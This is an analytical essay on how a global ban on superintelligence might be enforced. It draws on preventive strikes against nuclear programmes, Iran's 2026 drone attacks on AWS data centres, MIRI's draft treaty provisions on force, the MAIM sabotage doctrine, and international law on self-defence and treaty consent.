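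Israel's attack on Syria on 6 September 2007 had a more lasting effect. Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor near Deir ez-Zor that Syria had been building in secret with North Korean help. Syria was then a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in otherwise good standing, according to Vipin Narang's *Seeking the Bomb* (2022). The Syrian government denied that there had been a reactor, cleared the site and did not retaliate. Israel did not officially acknowledge the attack for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to respond.

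Nobody has found evidence that Syria rebuilt. The civil war that began in 2011 would have made rebuilding very difficult, but Assad had more than three years before that. The most plausible explanation is that Syria couldn't replace the reactor without foreign help. Iraq had thousands of engineers and plenty of oil money after Osirak, whereas Syria had bought almost everything from one supplier.

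Success of this kind is difficult to predict. *The Begin Doctrine*, a study of both raids by the Israeli institute INSS, lists risks including international sanctions, all-out war and the loss of better options that time might have brought. As an example of a better option, it cites Libya, which gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 after secret talks with Britain and the United States.

### North Korea

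North Korea shows what can happen when a state breaks the rules openly and nobody is willing to attack. In 1994 the Clinton administration drew up plans to bomb the reactor complex at Yongbyon. It expected North Korea to respond by shelling Seoul, and it negotiated instead. North Korea froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years, but North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium during that time.

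The deal collapsed in 2002, and in January 2003 North Korea announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Security Council imposed no sanctions for the withdrawal. It imposed the first broad sanctions in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test and almost four years after the withdrawal. Much harsher ones followed in 2016 and 2017, when the council banned most of the country's main exports and capped its oil imports. By then North Korea could make its own weapons. It has tested six and may now have about 50.

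Sanctions probably slowed the programme and certainly made it more expensive. But they came after the act they were meant to prevent, because China and Russia would not support serious pressure earlier.

North Korean officials have justified their nuclear weapons by pointing to Iraq and Libya. Saddam Hussein had no bomb when the United States invaded Iraq. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. North Korea's foreign ministry said during the 2011 intervention that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to prepare for aggression. The argument is self-serving, but a government deciding whether to trust a promise that it won't be attacked would look at the same cases.

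### Iran since June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began twelve days of attacks on Iran, and on 22 June the United States joined by bombing the nuclear complexes at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The attacks damaged an unfinished reactor and seven facilities that held nuclear material, according to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be running.

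President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the programme, but an early American intelligence report estimated that they had set it back by only a few months, as Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported for the Associated Press. Before the strikes, American agencies estimated that Iran would need three to six months to build a bomb. They later raised this to nine months to a year, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say* (2026). So the strikes added about six months to the time Iran would need. They may have delayed an actual bomb by much more or not at all, depending on whether Iran's leaders ever decide to build one.

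Iran's enriched uranium was the main thing that survived. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60% on the day the bombing began. Most of the work of enriching uranium to the roughly 90% used in weapons is already done at 60%. If enriched further, the stockpile would be enough for about ten bombs. In early 2026 the IAEA and Western governments believed that most of it was intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

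Its location is still uncertain. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in April 2026 that most of it was probably at Isfahan (Israel National News' *IAEA chief* (2026)). A few days later, The Straits Times reported that the agency believed about half was in a tunnel complex there. Neither estimate comes from an inspection. In February the IAEA saw regular traffic around the tunnel entrance in commercial satellite images and asked to visit, but Iran refused.

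Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law ten days after the American strikes. It agreed to new inspection procedures in September, but cancelled them in November after the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding more information. Iran and the United States resumed talks in early 2026, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, attended sessions in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and their first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

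The second campaign did little further damage to the nuclear programme. American aircraft mostly attacked conventional forces, the leadership and arms factories. Israel hit some nuclear sites, and satellite images showed damage to the entrances at Natanz and to a heavy-water plant. But in May the American estimate of Iran's breakout time was still nine months to a year. Some analysts told The Straits Times that the first campaign had left few major nuclear targets that anyone could easily and safely destroy.

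In November 2026 Iran still would not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites. The inspectors could not say where the highly enriched uranium or the 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material was, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran has allowed visits to its Bushehr power station, but argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States is threatening to attack. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

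IAEA inspectors are particularly worried about an enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025, the day the agency's board found the country in breach of its obligations. They planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing started that morning. They still don't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains uranium, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

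Some evidence suggests that the strikes are holding the programme back. In October Grossi said he saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). But if Iran were enriching uranium somewhere else, inspectors would be less likely to know than before the attacks. The Pentagon has hurried to test bombs that may penetrate deeper than those it used in 2025, with Iran's buried site at Pickaxe Mountain in mind (Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options*, 2026).

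For an enforcing body, losing inspectors matters as much as the six months gained. An attack that makes the next project harder to discover also weakens the threat of force against that project. Inspectors gained access to Iraq in 1991 because it had lost a ground war and needed the sanctions lifted. Air strikes alone led to inspectors losing access, in Iraq in 1998 and in Iran in 2025.

### Which programmes get attacked

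Attacks on nuclear facilities are uncommon. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen since 1941, including wartime raids. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) is the most systematic study of why they happen. Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities, and used statistical models to find what those cases had in common.

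States were more likely to attack a country's weapons programme, or seriously consider it, when they had already fought that country, when its government was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. The coefficient for past violent conflict was 2.845 (standard error 1.006), which is clearly above zero, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Another team reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same figures. This confirms the calculations, but the estimates still rest on a small number of attacks.

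Fuhrmann and Kreps also found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held attackers back. North Korea in 1994 fits that finding poorly, since fear of a war in Korea was a large part of why the United States didn't bomb. A government can seriously consider an attack despite the likely retaliation and still decide against it because of that risk.

Their second study, *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011), examines whether attacks work. It covers every case in which a state used force against a nuclear weapons programme to delay the bomb. This is much harder to assess statistically, because governments choose which programmes to attack.

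Suppose ten determined governments and ten half-hearted ones want nuclear weapons. If left alone, eight of the determined ones and two of the half-hearted ones get them. Now suppose other states bomb the programmes of all ten determined governments, and only six succeed. The bombing has cut their chance of success by a quarter, from 80% to 60%. But only 20% of the unbombed programmes succeed, so a simple comparison of the two groups would suggest that bombing tripled the chance of getting a weapon.

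The bias can also make strikes look more effective than they are. Air forces prefer targets they can destroy, such as a single reactor above ground in a country with weak defences, and a programme like that might have failed anyway. Of Iraq, Syria, Iran and North Korea, only North Korea has nuclear weapons, and only its nuclear programme was never bombed. But North Korea escaped attack partly because it was already dangerous, so the comparison doesn't show that bombing works.

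Given this, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, published in International Security, seems right that limited preventive attacks may halt a programme for a while, but that states with advanced nuclear abilities may respond by trying harder. They may also move the work underground while the attacker wrongly believes it has stopped.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

The 2026 war also gave the first evidence of what happens when a state attacks large data centres. On 1 March Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran said it had targeted the sites deliberately. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

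The blasts damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused more damage. AWS divides each region into zones so that one can fail without affecting the others, but the attack took two of the three Emirati zones offline at once. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that banks and payment services were among those affected.

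At the end of April, AWS still listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted and expected recovery to take several more months (Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026)). A second zone in Bahrain had failed that month, taking the whole region offline. In September, AWS gave up on recovering data held only in Bahrain or in one of the Emirati zones. It was still working on the other two Emirati zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027 (Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026)).

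After six months, Amazon, one of the world's richest companies, had not repaired the damage done by a few drones. But it had good reasons not to hurry, because it could serve customers from elsewhere and Iran might attack again. A government that wanted to resume a training run would probably rebuild faster.

Most AWS customers lost little permanently. After the first strike in Bahrain, AWS told them to move their work to other regions, and most had done so before the second zone failed, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. The Emirates still intend to build a large AI data centre, but they are revising the plans and may spread it over several sites or put parts of it underground.

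### Data centres and nuclear plants as targets

A data centre is in some ways easier to destroy than an enrichment plant. A centrifuge plant that can make enough uranium for a bomb each year may need less than a megawatt of electricity, so a government can hide it inside a mountain. The 100,000 H100 chips in the earlier example would need about 130 megawatts for the servers alone, and all of that power turns into heat. Burying the chips would protect them from most bombs, but an attacker could still shut the site down by destroying the power lines and cooling equipment, which would have to reach the surface.

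The difficulty is that an attack could leave copies of the model behind. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers it has learned. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single disk. To resume an interrupted training run, developers also need a record of its internal state, which together with the weights might take up 16 terabytes. A connection of ten gigabits a second could send all of this to another city in less than four hours.

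Suppose the violator in the earlier example, attacked on day 85 of a 230-day training run, has been sending such a copy away every day. The bombs destroy the chips but erase only about a day of training, and a second data centre of the same size could finish the run in about 146 days. An attack after training has finished may not remove the model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

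Iran's enriched uranium poses a similar problem, since it too preserves work already done and can be moved. But moving uranium doesn't change the amount, so inspectors who found all 440 kg could be confident that they had it all, whereas nobody could be sure of having found every copy of a set of weights.

The chips themselves are less of an advantage to the violator. Servers holding 100,000 H100s weigh roughly 1,600 tonnes, so about 80 heavy lorries could take them away before an attack. But the servers would be useless until someone found another site with enough power. If the attack destroyed them, most governments could not make replacements, because advanced AI chips come from very few factories. Iran, by contrast, builds its own centrifuges, and inspectors have had no access to the workshops since 2021. Under a strict embargo, a violator without an advanced chip factory would be more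 like Syria, which couldn't replace its reactor, than like Iran. China would be better placed because it makes its own AI chips.

Knowledge would also survive a strike. Israel says it killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, and Iran still has many others. After Osirak, Iraq's scientists looked for a method that didn't need a reactor and found a slower one. AI researchers who had lost their data centre would look for ways to train with fewer chips, and any they found would shorten the next breakout time.

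Bombing a data centre is therefore most useful early in training, against a state that has no second large cluster and can't buy or make more chips. If a state has several clusters, the enforcing body would have to attack them all within a short time, which would amount to war.

### Telling deterrence from delay

In Iraq in 1981 and in Iran, force delayed or diverted a weapons programme without ending the government's interest in such weapons. In Syria, force seems to have ended the programme. None of these is a case of deterrence, because each government had already gone ahead with its programme before it was attacked.

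It is less clear whether threats have changed governments' minds. After losing a war, Iraq gave up its weapons in the 1990s under sanctions, inspections and threats of bombing. North Korea froze its reactor in 1994 when it faced a possible attack, but it was also offered a good deal. Libya had been negotiating for years before the invasion of Iraq, and historians disagree about how much the invasion sped up Gaddafi's decision to give up his weapons programme. American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped designing a weapon in 2003 in response to international pressure, though Iran kept enriching uranium.

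The most successful threats may not appear in the record. A government that considers building a bomb but drops the idea because of how its rivals would respond leaves no reactor to find, and its leaders have good reason to say they never wanted a bomb. The American political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that this makes sanctions look less effective than they are. Governments that depend on the United States expect to be punished for starting a programme, so they don't start one. Those that start anyway are the ones that care least about sanctions, so the sanctions that the United States actually imposes usually fail. In the 1970s, South Korea and Taiwan backed down when the United States threatened to withdraw its support.

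The same reasoning applies to bombing, but it is easy to abuse. If a threat works best when it never has to be carried out, its supporters can count every country without nuclear weapons as a success, even though most countries never wanted them. To show that a threat worked, historians need private records showing that a government wanted the weapons and gave them up out of fear, and few governments have opened such records.

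Even the apparent successes are a weak guide to enforcing a ban on superintelligence. Iran enriched uranium to 60% for four years and, as far as anyone knows, never built a bomb, which some would credit to the threat of attack. Stopping a state just short of a nuclear weapon is a real achievement, but a ban on superintelligence would have to stop governments much earlier, because nobody knows which step would be the final one.

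## Force used by states under a treaty

MIRI's draft treaty, the most detailed plan for enforcing a ban, gives the treaty organisation no army. National governments keep their weapons, and Article XII sets out when a member may use them against a superintelligence project. Arms control treaties seldom do this. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its council recommend sanctions and take serious cases to the United Nations, but it doesn't authorise one member to attack another. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft could also have left out any mention of force. They included it because they think a threat deters better when everyone knows its terms, and because written authorisation can limit how force is used.

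### What Article XII permits

A member may take Protective Action when it has "credible evidence" that someone is trying to develop superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. The target can be a government or a company, inside or outside the treaty. For a large training run, evidence of its size is enough, because the draft presumes that such runs are aimed at superintelligence. An undeclared cluster of chips or a banned research project can also justify an attack, but the attacker would have to show that the work was aimed at superintelligence. The list of breaches that justify force does not include refusing a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. The draft doesn't define "credible", and the attacking government decides for itself whether its evidence qualifies.

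Any action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Members should first try trade sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. They may skip these steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Every training run eventually finishes, so a government could describe almost any run as time-sensitive, and this exception could cover most of the cases the rule was meant for.

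The permitted means range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military attacks on AI hardware and on facilities that directly enable AI development. A power station might count as such a facility even if it also supplied a city. Members must limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which leaves commanders a lot of discretion.

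The draft forbids members from using Protective Action as a pretext for taking territory or resources, changing a government or pursuing wider military aims. It bans annexation and permanent occupation, but not temporary occupation. The American and Israeli campaign that began in February 2026 with the killing of Iran's supreme leader would have been very hard to fit within these limits.

The attacker must also publish a statement, at the start or "as soon as security permits", that explains the purpose of the action, names the activities and assets it targets, says what would end it, and promises to stop when that happens. The statement would give the target a way to end the attack and give reviewers claims to check. The requirement suits an air raid better than covert sabotage, because a government that had secretly corrupted a rival's training run might decide that security never permitted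 an announcement.

The attacker must stop when the coalition certifies that the banned activity has ended, when someone has verified that the target has surrendered or lost its chips, or when the attacker concludes that the threat is over. Other members promise not to treat a "measured" action as a provocation or answer it with reprisals or sanctions. As written, this promise also binds a target that is a party to the treaty.

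Afterwards, the treaty's Executive Council reviews the attack. If the Council finds the attack unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can demand that the attacker accept more monitoring or give up chips. It can also call for sanctions or recommend Protective Action against the attacker.

### Acting first and being judged later

Nobody has to approve an attack in advance, but the draft offers a quicker alternative to force. A suspected member has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then order a challenge inspection, and the member must let the inspectors in within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues hope that governments will wait for a ruling, but they concede that no agreement could stop a government from doing what it thinks its security requires.

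The explanation and the inspectors' arrival would take about six days, plus the council's deliberations, for which the draft sets no deadline. In the earlier example of a 230-day training run, six days would be only about 3% of the run. If better algorithms had cut training to 26 days, the same delay would take up nearly a quarter of it. The case for letting a state act first is therefore weak while training is slow and becomes stronger as training speeds up, but the draft gives states the same freedom in both situations.

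Judging an attack afterwards would also be difficult because it might destroy the evidence. The treaty's technical staff would have records of approved runs at a monitored site, and these could clear the attacked state. But at an undeclared site, the chips and their logs might be destroyed, and the best remaining evidence would be whatever intelligence the attacker chose to release.

### A council of two

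Under Article III, the council starts with two members, the United States and China. They appoint the head of the technical body, set the budget and approve challenge inspections. The draft requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions, and either country can veto a decision by the technical body. Other governments may join the discussion by invitation, but they have no vote unless the founders admit them to the council. Amendments take effect for every member once the council agrees. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that no AI treaty could work without these two countries, and that a small group can change the rules quickly.

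Suppose the United States bombed a Brazilian data centre that had complied with every limit, because an American company wanted to get rid of a competitor. Brazil would complain to a council on which the United States held one of two seats. The draft does not require an accused member to abstain. The United States could block a finding of abuse unless the parties decided that such a finding was not a "proactive" decision. It could also prevent an official inspection of the remains of the site. If the bombing continued, it could veto the certificate that would require it to stop.

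Brazil's friends have promised not to retaliate, but their promise covers only attacks that meet the conditions of Article XII. The body responsible for deciding whether this attack met them would be deadlocked, so Brazil's friends would have to decide for themselves. If they imposed sanctions, the United States could accuse them of breaking the treaty.

If the United States were building banned AI rather than misusing force, its veto would also protect it from inspection and condemnation, but China could still sabotage the American project without asking the council. Requiring the council's approval before every attack would protect Brazil from a false accusation, but it would also let either founder veto action against itself. That veto is the best argument for letting states act alone. The argument is limited in practice because a Chinese air raid on Virginia could start a nuclear war,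 so permission to act alone would mostly expose weaker countries to attack.

China might be Brazil's best protection. The draft gives both founders everything the technical body learns, and each also runs its own verification. If Chinese analysts knew the Brazilian site had been clean, China could publish the evidence, provided it had a reason to help. But if the two founders agreed on the attack, nobody else on the council could object. The founders could also agree to amend the treaty to raise their own limits.

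The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book contains a related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which has similar rules on force but a different council.

| | Scher and colleagues | *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The United States and China at first | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members |
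| Challenge inspections | Consensus | Majority |
| Ruling on an attack | Apparently consensus | Majority |
| Data on approved training runs | The technical body passes everything to the United States and China | The agency keeps the data to itself unless it finds a violation, then gives all members enough to judge |
| Budget | Council members pay | All members pay |

Under the sister draft, ten of the fifteen members make a quorum, so six governments could condemn an American attack if a majority means a majority of those present. Brazil would get a fairer hearing, but somebody would still have to impose the penalty on the United States. The American government might also refuse to join a treaty that gave six other governments this power. The sister draft, too, lets a member attack on its own judgement before the council has met.

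### Sabotage without a treaty

MAIM does without the council. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a technology executive, developed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state close to superintelligence endangers its rivals, because everyone may die if it loses control of the system, and it can dominate everyone else if it keeps control. They therefore expect rivals to disable such a project before it finishes. They think the United States and China are already in this position and only need to recognise it.

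Their example of an escalation ladder has five levels:

1. Spies read AI developers' messages and break into their phones and offices.
2. Covert saboteurs steal model weights, quietly spoil training runs or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or their power plants, or delete code.
4. Armed forces attack data centres or power plants physically.
5. The conflict widens to attacks on many data centres and threats against targets unconnected with AI.

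They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. A state could bury its data centre to protect it, but they estimate construction would take three to five times as long and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and bribed employees could still reach the computers, and saboteurs would have years to interfere with construction.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium. They argue that armed forces want the very capabilities that would trigger the pause, and that states will break a treaty that has no threat of force behind it. MIRI agrees that a treaty needs the threat of force, but its draft prohibits anyone from training above a published limit. Under MAIM, by contrast, a state attacks when it believes a rival's project poses an unacceptable risk, and it can keep developing its own AI in the meantime. Hendrycks and colleagues don't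 intend the standoff to last for decades. They hope the threat of sabotage will push states towards inspections, which would allow stronger AI to be developed without a bid for dominance.

### The main objections to MAIM

Rivals may not be able to see how far a project has got. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) compares MAIM with Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes on rogue data centres. According to the essay, Yudkowsky's plan assumes that other states can detect some level of progress and interrupt it before anyone builds smarter-than-human AI. MAIM assumes this too. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher think the assumption probably holds at present, because training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialised chips, but they warn that this could change.

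Barnett and Scher also point out that MAIM would require AI companies to protect their models well enough to keep them from terrorists, but loosely enough that foreign governments could watch and sabotage the work. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this. They would guard against terrorists and disloyal employees, but think keeping out a superpower is implausible. One reason is that more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and expelling them would hurt the United States.

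Automated research would be particularly hard to observe. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does excellent research at 100 times human speed. Even if they sped up progress only tenfold, they would fit a decade of development into a year. The copies could run on chips that foreign governments already knew about, so satellite images might show nothing new. If a rival took two months to confirm what was happening, the copies would have made as much progress in that time as previously took 20 months.

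To address this, they propose giving states better information. States could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and AI systems might eventually inspect code on site and report only whether the project broke the rules. They describe this idea as speculative. Inspections would also bring MAIM closer to a treaty, because the two sides would have to agree on the rules being checked.

Vague red lines are another weakness. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. AI development has no single event like this. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the escalation ladder common knowledge and to spare data centres that only run consumer services. But their account of deterrence includes no measurable limit like MIRI's, so a government could follow their advice and still not know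 which of its projects a rival would attack.

The threat also depends on what governments believe about AI. The argument starts from a forecast, set out in Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, gives reasons for doubt in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, since a state would still have to apply it to useful tasks at a reasonable cost. He also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for China but is less of a guiding goal for its AI industry than for Silicon Valley.

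If Chinese leaders see AGI mainly as a commercial technology, they may not want to sabotage an American project. Stokes adds that AGI might emerge so gradually that nobody could say when it had arrived. A threat to act just before that moment would then be hard to carry out.

Sabotage could also escalate into war. Barnett and Scher rate that risk as high in a world that relies on threats of sabotage, and low under the coordinated halt they favour. Both researchers work for MIRI, and the ratings are their own judgements. Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce the risk by improving cyberattacks, so that states would seldom need missiles, and by building large data centres far from cities.

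Quiet cyberattacks would create a different danger. Training runs often go wrong without any interference, and Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage because it hides sabotage. But sabotage that nobody notices can't warn a rival to stop, and an accident can look like sabotage. If 20 of every 100 large training runs failed by accident and saboteurs ruined two more, only one failure in eleven would be an attack, and a frightened government might retaliate for an accident.

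In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by restating MAIM's premise that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They argue that threats of sabotage are therefore likely in any case, and that governments should try to stabilise them. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes that states will leave each other's projects alone, but a weaker one to MIRI, which also expects threats and would attach them to a published limit. MAIM's practical advantage is that it could begin without a treaty, which Trump's opposition to global regulation makes unlikely for now.

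### Planning to intervene or to survive an attack

Stokes recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, but he doesn't call for an attack on Chinese data centres. After his report came out, he said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify intervening. That work would also be useful preparation under a treaty, because Article XII doesn't define "credible evidence".

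Two of Stokes's other recommendations fit poorly with a ban. He wants the United States to keep its technology from helping China's AI development, and to prepare to copy or steal AGI if China gets it first. A government enforcing a ban could not keep a stolen copy of the banned system. His recommendations also would not commit the United States to stopping its own work. He does want talks with China about AGI, but none of his recommendations promises China that restraint would keep its data centres safe.

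In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) prefer to make AI infrastructure more resilient. In nuclear strategy, a country rides out an attack if it can survive the first strike and still respond. If America's AI industry could survive sabotage, a rival would gain less by attacking it, and the United States would have less reason to panic in a crisis.

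Hendrycks and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the Cold War. They cite the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences and so stayed vulnerable to each other, and they want states to agree not to fortify data centres. Both lessons have some basis, because nuclear deterrence depended on protected missiles as well as exposed cities. An enforcing body would side with Hendrycks and colleagues, because backup sites and spare power supplies would protect a violator from surprise attack just as well as they would protect a lawful AI company.

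### Whether a training run counts as an attack

MIRI's draft bases its licence to use force on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which is a bold claim. The companion draft makes the same claim and notes that it was written without much expertise in international law.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other. The two main exceptions are self-defence and action authorised by the Security Council. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that where using force would be illegal, threatening to use it is illegal too. Deterrence requires a public threat to bomb data centres, and that threat therefore raises the same legal problem as the bombing.

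Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers take these words literally. Others also allow force against an attack that is about to happen. They usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada, which British forces destroyed in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that such an act was justified only if the need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". The International Court has never settled the dispute, but in a 2005 case between Congo and Uganda it held that Article 51 does not let states use force merely to protect what they see as their security interests.

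Training an AI is not an armed attack in the ordinary sense, and even a training run that worried everyone might be months from producing anything dangerous. The closest precedent is Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor. Israel claimed self-defence, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. In 2004 a panel of senior figures appointed by the UN secretary-general accepted that a state could strike first against an imminent attack, but said it should take evidence of more distant dangers to the Security Council.

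Some lawyers understand "imminent" more broadly. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed tests for attacks by terrorists and other armed groups, including how probable the attack is, how much harm it would do, and whether the defender will have another chance to prevent it. Advocates of a ban could argue that superintelligence easily passes the last two tests. If it killed everyone, no state could use a right of self-defence that began only after the attack.

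The difficulty is that nobody can say how likely any particular training run is to produce the fatal system. An argument that justified bombing every run above MIRI's ceiling would also justify China bombing American companies today, since they already train models above it, and the American government would be unlikely to accept that.

Self-defence also fits poorly because MIRI mainly fears an accident, in which a government loses control of its AI without meaning to attack anyone. International law has a separate plea of necessity for grave and imminent dangers, including accidents. In 1967 a Liberian-registered tanker, the *Torrey Canyon*, ran aground off Cornwall, and British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the oil before it reached the coast. No government protested, and a treaty two years later let coastal states intervene on the high seas after such accidents. But the wreck was outside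 any state's territory, and necessity can't excuse a breach of the most fundamental rules of international law, which most lawyers think include the ban on aggression.

The lower levels of the escalation ladder are easier to justify legally. International law permits states to answer a treaty breach with proportionate measures that would otherwise be illegal, as long as they do so without using force. Sanctions qualify, and so might a cyber operation that only corrupted a training run. Many lawyers would treat an operation like Stuxnet as a use of force, because it physically destroyed machines. A well-defended project is therefore most likely to withstand the measures that are easiest to justify.

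### Consent given in advance

A treaty could provide a legal basis other than self-defence for using force against its members. A government may invite foreign troops onto its territory, so the treaty's members might agree in advance to let others destroy any banned project they start. The African Union's founding treaty has a clause of this type, which allows the organisation to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, but only after the assembly of member governments has decided to. The African Union has never sent troops under this clause.

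Cyprus is a more worrying precedent for a licence that one state can use alone. In a 1960 treaty, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the island's independence. If they could not act together, each could act alone, with the "sole aim" of restoring the arrangements the treaty set up. Turkey cited this clause when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek military government. Turkish troops are still in the north more than 50 years later, and lawyers still dispute whether the clause allowed military force at all. Article XII states its limits more fully, but it too lets the state that sent the troops decide when they have achieved their purpose, unless the coalition certifies that sooner.

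Lawyers also disagree about whether a government can revoke consent it gave in advance. A government that had decided to violate the ban would probably announce that it no longer consented to foreign attacks. Some lawyers hold that its earlier promise would bind it until it had properly withdrawn from the treaty. Others hold that consent must exist when the force is used. If they are right, an attack on an unwilling member would need a justification beyond the treaty itself, because the Charter overrides any conflicting treaty.

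The licence to use force is weakest against states that never joined the treaty. Article XII allows attacks on non-members that breach its rules, but under the law of treaties, an agreement does not bind a country that has not accepted it. A non-member that trained a model above the ceiling would therefore not have breached any obligation under the treaty. The parties could agree not to punish one another for bombing that country, but they could not waive its rights.

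The clearest legal route to force against a non-member is through the Security Council, which can act against any threat to peace without waiting for an armed attack. The council can also set rules for all states, as it did in 2004 when it required them to take measures to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. It could set similar rules for superintelligence and authorise force against violators, if none of its five permanent members vetoed this.

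## An international authority with forces of its own

The founders of the United Nations wanted the Security Council to have troops ready to carry out such decisions. In Article 43 of the Charter, every member promises to make armed forces and facilities available to the council, on terms to be settled in separate agreements. Eighty years later, no government has signed one. Even with those agreements, the troops would still have belonged to their own governments, so the council would not have had a standing force of its own.

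### Why the Security Council has no troops

The Military Staff Committee, which represents the military chiefs of the council's five permanent members, was responsible for designing the force. In April 1947 it produced 41 draft articles, and the five delegations agreed on 25 of them. On most of the rest, the Soviet Union disagreed with the other four.

They disagreed about the force's size. The American estimate was twenty divisions (over 300,000 troops), 1,250 bombers and 2,250 fighters, while the Soviet estimate was twelve divisions and about a third as many aircraft. *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020) gives the American figures as what the United States expected to supply, though histories of the committee usually treat them as the American estimate for the whole force.

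They also disagreed about what each should contribute. The Soviet Union wanted the five powers to supply equal forces of the same kinds. The others wanted contributions of comparable value, so that the United States could send ships and aircraft while China sent infantry. Under the Soviet proposal, the power weakest in each branch would have limited what the others could contribute to it, and China had almost no navy. But the Soviet worry was also reasonable, because a UN fleet made up mostly of American ships would in effect have been under American control.

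The argument over bases had the same cause. Soviet delegates wanted each contingent to stay in its own country until the council called on it, and to return within 90 days of completing its task. The other governments wanted to keep their contingents wherever they already had the right to station troops. The Soviet Union saw this as UN approval for Western bases around its borders. By the summer of 1948 the committee had told the council that it could make no further progress.

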